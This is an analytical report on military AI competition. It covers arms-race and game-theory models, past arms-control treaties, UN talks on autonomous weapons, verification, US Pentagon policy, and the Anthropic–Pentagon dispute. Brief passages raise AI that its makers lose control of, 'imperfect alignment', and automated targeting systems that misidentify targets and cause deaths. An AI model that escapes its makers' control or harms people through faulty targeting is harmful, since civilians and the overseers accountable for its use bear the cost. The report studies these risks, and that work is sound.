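Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons and kept to the agreement for years, so they are not always forced to race. The agreements that lasted longest mostly covered things a rival could count from outside, such as battleships and missile sites. Much of military AI is software, which is far easier to hide. In November 2026, governments agreed only to spend two more years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, and left open whether the rules will be binding.

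### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews, describes two countries with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which make a country arm even if its rival has no weapons.

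Suppose both countries have a burden of 0.5 and a grievance of 10. If each reacts to the other at a rate of 0.3, their arms level off at 50 units each, where 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0. If each reacts at 0.6, the reaction outweighs the burden and both arm faster and faster. The table shows each country's arms if both start from zero and the rates are per year.

| Year | Reaction 0.3 | Reaction 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
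| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 49 | 639 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,909 |

In general, the build-up levels off if the product of the two countries' restraint rates (a × b) is greater than the product of their reaction rates (k × l). One country that reacts weakly can therefore be enough to make it level off. If a country that reacts at 0.6 faces one that reacts at 0.3, their arms settle at about 157 and 114 units respectively.

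Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when each pair would be stable. If each of three countries reacts at 0.3 to each of the other two, its total reaction is 0.6, and the build-up again grows without limit.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Their spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race. But spending can also grow that way because of each country's own arms industry, or because both sides fear someone else. Smith reports that later studies found only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both tested nuclear weapons.

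It is even less clear what x and y in Richardson's equations would be for military AI. They could stand for money, chips, drones or trained units, and a country might be ahead on one and behind on another. Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Two games

Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that nobody in Richardson's model makes a choice. Game theory adds choices. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

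In the prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race alone:

| Your result in the prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 1 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives a country a better result in both columns, so both countries race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because even a country that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

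The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. Each country most prefers that both hold back:

| Your result in the stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 1 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

The only difference between the tables is that the 3 and the 4 are swapped, but now the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If we treat the numbers as amounts, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If being left behind were much worse, say −4 instead of 1, the country would need to be about 86 percent sure. Two countries that both prefer restraint may still race because each fears the other will, but inspections and reassurance could persuade them to hold back.

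At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and not wanting to limit themselves compared with adversaries, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). American politicians often describe the fear of being left behind, and Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This fear does not show that a country must race whatever its rival does, because being left behind is the worst outcome in both games. A country must race regardless only if racing alone is also better for it than mutual restraint.

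The race could be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on what the leader wins. If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the prisoner's dilemma would be a good description. If rivals catch up within months, racing alone gains little, and the stag hunt becomes more plausible.

Winning the race might also harm the winner. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that AI developers are racing but argues that going fast is not clearly in their own interest. If a country is likely to lose control of the AI it builds, holding back could be the better choice whatever its rival does. An essay in TIME describes a common reply, that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will build the AI first. This is a good reason to hurry only if the careful laboratory knows how to build it much more safely.

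Countries also make this choice repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that breaks an agreement gets 4 a year instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and then both get 2. If each country values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's, and both always race after a discovery, cheating leaves a country better off only if it stays hidden for at least seven years. So even rivals who would each prefer to race while the other holds back may keep an agreement if they can detect cheating quickly. This reasoning fails if a country can win permanently before anyone notices it is cheating.

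### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

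A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When the parameter µ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

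up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies with µ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
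| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A disaster is less likely when teams are less hostile to each other and when success depends more on skill than on risk-taking. Adding teams usually makes it more likely. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader lowers its safety level just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it.

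In that last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead can take every precaution. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. This is worrying if the published gap of a few months between American and Chinese AI models is accurate, since companies can also see from the rankings how close their rivals are.

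This does not mean countries should keep everything secret, because the model deals with information about who is ahead, while inspectors would look for signs that a rival has broken a limit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They suggest that teams could reduce the danger by sharing discoveries, merging or adopting common aims. But their model assumes that the race ends when one team wins, so it fits a contest for superintelligence better than the continuing competition between drones and jammers.

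Even without a foreign rival, a military may cut corners to meet a deadline. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

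### Does talk of a race bring one about?

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for what countries are doing with AI, and quotes the political scientist Heather Roff, who wrote that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", a contest over whose organisations can put AI to use.

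Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because it encourages governments to cut corners on safety and discourages them from working together. Arbel and Tokson say the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is one such case. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it might soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still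 too high.

The United States was in fact ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In Richardson's terms, it was reacting to a false value of y. The Soviet Union built up its own force and by 1972 had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. American fears were not the only cause of the Soviet buildup, since the Soviet Union had also had to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

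A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that AI statistics are so numerous, and agreement on which matter so limited, that someone can support almost any story about who is ahead by choosing carefully among them.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) replies that the rivalry is real. He argues that AI is becoming central to military power, and that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept limits on the race to superintelligence while several other countries and private companies pursue it too. Ferguson invests in AI companies, which such limits might hurt. But Kempkey and colleagues also find that arms race dynamics are already visible in military AI, and the Chinese military's contracts and American drone programmes show that both countries are arming with AI.

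During the missile gap, the Soviet Union was a real rival that was building missiles, but the United States overestimated how many. Similarly, China and the United States can be real rivals in military AI and still overestimate each other. Real rivals can also agree to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main agreements on nuclear weapons while they were still enemies.

### Did earlier agreements hold?

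In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to largely stop building battleships for ten years. They limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and scrapped many ships, including some still under construction. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard, so rivals had a good chance of noticing an extra one.

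The Washington Naval Treaty ended the battleship race but shifted some of the competition to other types of ship. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built more of them. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Second World War. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936 after almost fifteen years.

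The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted thirty years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each against nuclear missiles, and later reduced the limit to one site each, with up to 100 interceptors. Each had reason to fear that it would have to build many more missiles to get through if the other built a nationwide defence. Both could watch for violations by satellite, because a missile defence needs very large radars.

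In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty stayed in force despite the violation until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, has no system of inspections. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. A rival could not easily detect this, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much of the same equipment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials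 blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

This is much longer than the seven years after which cheating became worthwhile in the earlier example. Yet the Soviet Union seems to have gained little, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country can accept a ban it cannot verify if it can do without the weapon even when its rival cheats. An army fighting under drones probably could not do without AI guidance if its rival cheated.

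The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) prefers another precedent, the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people, which governments agreed to before anyone had used such weapons widely. It argues that governments should likewise restrict autonomous weapons before they spread. But the laser ban may have been easier to agree on because armies gave up little.

### Talks on military AI

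Governments have so far agreed mainly on principles. In 2023 the US State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 countries joined, according to CNAS's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025), which urges the Trump administration to build on the declaration. It is not binding, and neither China nor Russia joined.

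The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits' declarations are also non-binding, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes how support for them has fallen.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
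| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present at first signed the document, which sets out 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and thorough testing. Spain's foreign ministry later published a list of 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine. Dawn reports that some countries hesitated because of tensions between the United States and Europe, and that others were uncomfortable with the document's more concrete policies. So the falling numbers do not necessarily mean that governments now care less about the risks.

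The document leaves out a proposal for a binding agreement to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes this to nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to accept conditions on their arsenals. All of them voted against, or abstained on, a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. But in November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping had jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. They gave up little by doing so, because neither was likely to want a machine to make that decision.

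Talks on a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments also used to ban blinding lasers. From 2024, a group of experts worked under a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reported that by then more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. These countries included 66 of the convention's 128 members.

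The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was narrowed during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

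Countries thus have until 2028 to draw up an instrument whose contents and legal force are still undecided. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, considers this a failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but Russia and the United States can each still veto the result.

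Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. No single country could then block it, but the largest military powers might stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. This suggests that countries may drop a limit they have accepted when a rival that has not accepted it becomes more threatening.

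### What could inspectors check?

Ferguson considers reliable verification of AI nearly impossible, because states can hide or falsify software and training data. For example, two identical drones might run programs that differ only in whether a person must approve each attack. An inspector could read the code, but the owner could load a different version after the inspector left, far more quickly than a navy could enlarge a battleship.

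Inspections also carry a risk for the country that allows them, because an inspector who learns how a drone recognises a tank may also learn how to make the drone miss one. Ferguson expects governments to refuse inspections for this reason. A country that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project needs the same sort of information to know when the rival has gone too far.

Some limits would be easier to check than others, because they concern equipment or behaviour.

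| Possible limit | What a rival could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training large models | Data centres, electricity use and chip sales | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Number of large uncrewed ships or aircraft | Shipyards, airfields and exercises | Convert civilian vehicles |
| Distance that autonomous vessels keep from a rival's ships | Radar and ordinary observation | Blame a malfunction |
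| Human approval of each attack | Tamper-resistant records, if the state shares them | Change the software or hold back records |

The largest data centres are hard to hide, but the smuggling of chips into China shows how much hardware could go undetected. A limit on large training runs would also do little to restrict small attack drones, whose guidance software runs on cheap computers. It might slow the race to superintelligence without affecting a war like the one in Ukraine.

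A state could prove some things about its software without revealing the code. It could give the other side a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the program that changes if anyone alters it. If one of the state's drones later hit a hospital, investigators could check the software on a recovered drone against the hash. This would show whether the state had used the version it declared. It would not show whether that version was safe, and the state might have declared only some of its programs.

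Rules about behaviour can be verified with the least access to a rival's military systems. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should act near each other, to avoid collisions and misunderstandings. Each side could see for itself whether the other complied. Similar rules could require autonomous vessels to stay away from a rival's missile submarines or to signal that they are uncrewed.

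Scharre considers how to prevent machines from escalating a conflict faster than people can react. He compares the risk to that in stock markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes and regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator can halt a war, so governments would have to build in the pauses themselves. They could do this partly out of self-interest, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval before escalating also protects its owner from starting a war by accident.

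## Do ethical and legal limits cost a military speed it cannot spare?

Some limits slow a military down, but most add little delay compared with the time it takes to buy equipment and retrain units. Some also prevent failures that would take longer to fix. In 2026 the Pentagon still decided that moving too slowly was the greater danger. It also fell out with Anthropic, a major AI supplier, over two restrictions on military use of its models.

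### The argument for speed

The case for loosening limits rests on three premises:

1. Adversaries will not accept the limits that we accept.
2. Whoever fields a capability first gains a real advantage.
3. Limits slow us down enough to lose that advantage.

If all three are true, it seems the limits must give way. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because delay also kills people. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan died while they waited for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Such deaths are easier to overlook than those caused by a faulty weapon, because a two-year delay usually doesn't lead to an investigation.

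Rivals refuse some limits. China and Russia stayed out of the 2023 political declaration on military AI, and Russia and the United States both resist binding rules at the UN. But rivals have their own reasons to be careful. China's leaders want firm control over their army, and Chinese military researchers have published concerns that an enemy could feed their AI false signals. A rival that skips tests will also field more weapons that fail. And a rival's conduct does not release a state from its own legal duties. The states that joined the Geneva Conventions promised to respect them "in all circumstances".

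How much being first matters depends on the kind of race. In Ukraine, it has usually given one side an advantage only until the other found a countermeasure. It would matter far more if AI were speeding up AI research many times over, but an AI system that did not do what its makers intended would then also be more dangerous.

AI models improve by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, a military that spent an extra month testing every new model would, by a rough estimate, use models a little over one point weaker on average than it could have had. That is about a seventh of the leading models' 8-point advantage over the best open-weight models in early 2026. The delay would matter more just after a big jump in ability, and more still in cyber defence, where attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours.

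The argument also depends on a premise its supporters often leave out, that the lost time would do more harm than the failures the limits prevent. This premise has to be judged separately for each limit.

### From "responsible AI" to "speed wins"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. A June 2022 strategy for applying the principles presented responsible AI as a way to make forces more effective, because soldiers would not use systems they did not trust. When the Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons in January 2023, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said the change would help the United States lead in safety as well as in new systems (Edwards, 2023).

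In a Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out his AI strategy, Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the term, so "imperfect alignment" could mean a chatbot misreading a request or a drone attacking the wrong vehicle. The unclassified text gives no estimate of the risk from moving too slowly or from imperfect alignment.

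Hegseth ordered several changes to back this up:

- The armed forces should have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and the Pentagon should make this a primary criterion when it chooses suppliers.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" should meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that is not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials had to remove "blockers".
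- Within 180 days, by 8 July, every contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use".

He also changed what the Pentagon meant by "responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he said the Pentagon needed models without ideological tuning or supplier restrictions on lawful military uses. The memorandum does not mention the 2020 principles, but it requires officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy.

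The best argument for Hegseth's approach is that a military learns about tools by using them. He wanted units to try new ones, report problems within days and get updates faster than an enemy could adapt, much as Ukrainian drone makers do. This works well when mistakes do little harm, as when an AI assistant summarizes a supply report poorly. It works less well for a system that helps choose targets, because its mistakes may harm civilians who cannot report them.

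### What NSPM-11 changed and kept

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, replacing one issued by President Biden. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy from several suppliers. It also keeps much of the older approach. Agencies must test AI systems for reliability, commanders remain responsible for how their units use AI, and nobody may use it for unlawful surveillance. Officials had 120 days to propose standard testing methods.

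The new provisions mostly concern suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Readers disagree about how much the memorandum changed. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, give separate and more favourable assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who ran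 the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, finds more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as requirements that an agency must meet together.

The text supports Horowitz's view that much of the policy survived. But officials who must choose between meeting a deadline and completing a test may follow Hegseth's strategy, in which he tells them which risk to accept.

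### The rules on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. There was no public sign of an update by early December, so the January 2023 version seems to still be in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without publishing the new one.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its stated aim is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a base from sudden, large missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is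 an urgent military need.

The directive allows a weapon that has passed the reviews to choose and attack targets without further human approval. Many people believe that it requires a person to approve every attack. An American colonel who worked on defences against drones said so in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". The directive therefore slows the military less than many of its critics and some of its supporters assume.

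Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version from the other side, calling it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of such weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for updating the definitions rather than writing new ones.

### What each limit costs

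"Limits" covers several things that take very different amounts of time.

| Limit | Time it can cost | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Days for some software, years for some aircraft | A system that works in trials but not in the field |
| Legal review | Little if lawyers start early, more if they start late | Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks |
| Human judgement over force | Seconds to about an hour per attack | Attacks on the wrong target |
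| Suppliers' conditions of use | None for permitted uses, months if the military has to change supplier | Uses that the supplier considers unsafe or wrong |

### Testing

Testing probably causes the longest delays, such as the Fire Scout helicopter's six years between first flight and operations.

Testing can show commanders that a program is much less accurate than its confidence scores suggest. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force program meant to recognise missiles in images, according to the news site Defense One. Its developers had trained it on pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When they gave it pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence score was 90 percent.

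Fielded systems can have similar weaknesses. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Maven targeting system did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Maven has changed a lot since then, but a unit that had tested it only in good weather would not have known that it was much less accurate in snow.

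Testing can even save time. Suppose a test takes t months and has a probability p of catching a fault that would otherwise put the system out of use for T months. The test saves time on average if

p × T > t

The V-22 Osprey had two fatal crashes in 2000, after its managers had skipped most of the planned tests of one dangerous condition. The second crash involved a leaking hydraulic line and a software fault, and the Osprey did not fly for about 17 months afterward. A two-month test would save time on average if it had more than a 12 percent chance of catching a fault that serious. This calculation leaves out the 23 people who died in the two crashes and the possibility that an enemy acts during the two months of testing.

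The 30-day rule makes testing harder because a new AI model differs substantially from the old one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, explains that the company cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon then test each model before approving it. Good results from the previous model are therefore weak evidence about the next one. Testers can rerun the same automated checks in a day or two, but those checks may miss new faults.

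### Legal review

States that joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether any new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers can do most of this work while engineers are still developing the weapon. AI complicates these reviews because an update may change what the weapon attacks, so somebody has to decide which updates need a new review.

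Lawyers also advise commanders on individual attacks, and staff keep lists of places that forces must not strike. In October 2015 an American gunship took off early to help troops in the Afghan city of Kunduz, so its crew missed the normal briefing and did not have the list of protected sites, which included a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. American investigators blamed human errors and equipment failures. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a check taking only minutes, such as loading a list, might prevent a disastrous mistake. Software could load the list faster than people, which would make this limit less of a burden.

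Legal advice restrains a commander only if the lawyer feels free to say no. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks". A military that permits "any lawful use" of AI depends more on its lawyers than one with additional rules.

### Human judgement over force

The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing the two men on board. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not check with others who had more information, and they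 had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

On 2 April a Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after misidentifying the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, an officer had ordered the crew only to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

A person decided to fire on the Tornado, so a rule requiring human approval for each attack would not have saved its crew. The Patriot crew needed more time, better information and more reason to doubt the computer. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft.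 At an error rate of one in a million, three million chances would produce about three mistakes. The board recommended giving operators more control.

The delay from human judgement also matters most in missile defence, where there may be only a minute to act. There is usually more time to choose targets on the ground. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. If an analyst spent ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take about 57 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. The military would mainly need a few more trained staff, and the checks need not delay the strikes.

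Reports from Gaza suggest that hurried checks can let targeting errors through. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 cited Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender, a program that scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that it marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. If that error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts had to examine every target independently.

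Human approval can become a formality. If commanders want more targets than their staff can examine, they can comply with a rule requiring human approval without anyone exercising judgement.

### Suppliers' conditions of use

Companies that sell AI to the armed forces may forbid certain uses in the contract. A military then risks having a supplier refuse help during an operation. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. A military has good reason to want to know in advance what its equipment will do, and NSPM-11's ban on remote switches addresses this concern.

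A military can plan around a written contract condition more easily than a sudden refusal. The condition causes no delay until the military wants to do something the contract forbids.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The national security version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and allowed hacking operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But Anthropic always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For more than a year the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security risk, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

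That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

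The Pentagon thought that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a company should not have a veto. Anthropic's conditions were stricter than official policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Having to make such a call during an operation would slow the forces down.

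On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

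Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited the company's statements to the press and said that one of its leaders had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no technical way to access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that it had not objected to that operation.

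The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts have disagreed from the start.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Rules for Anthropic at a preliminary stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Finds the government's actions unlawful |
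| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company. Lin noted that agencies were meanwhile discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from any supplier. Afterwards Anthropic said it still wanted to work productively with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

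The ruling left the designation under the other law in place. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

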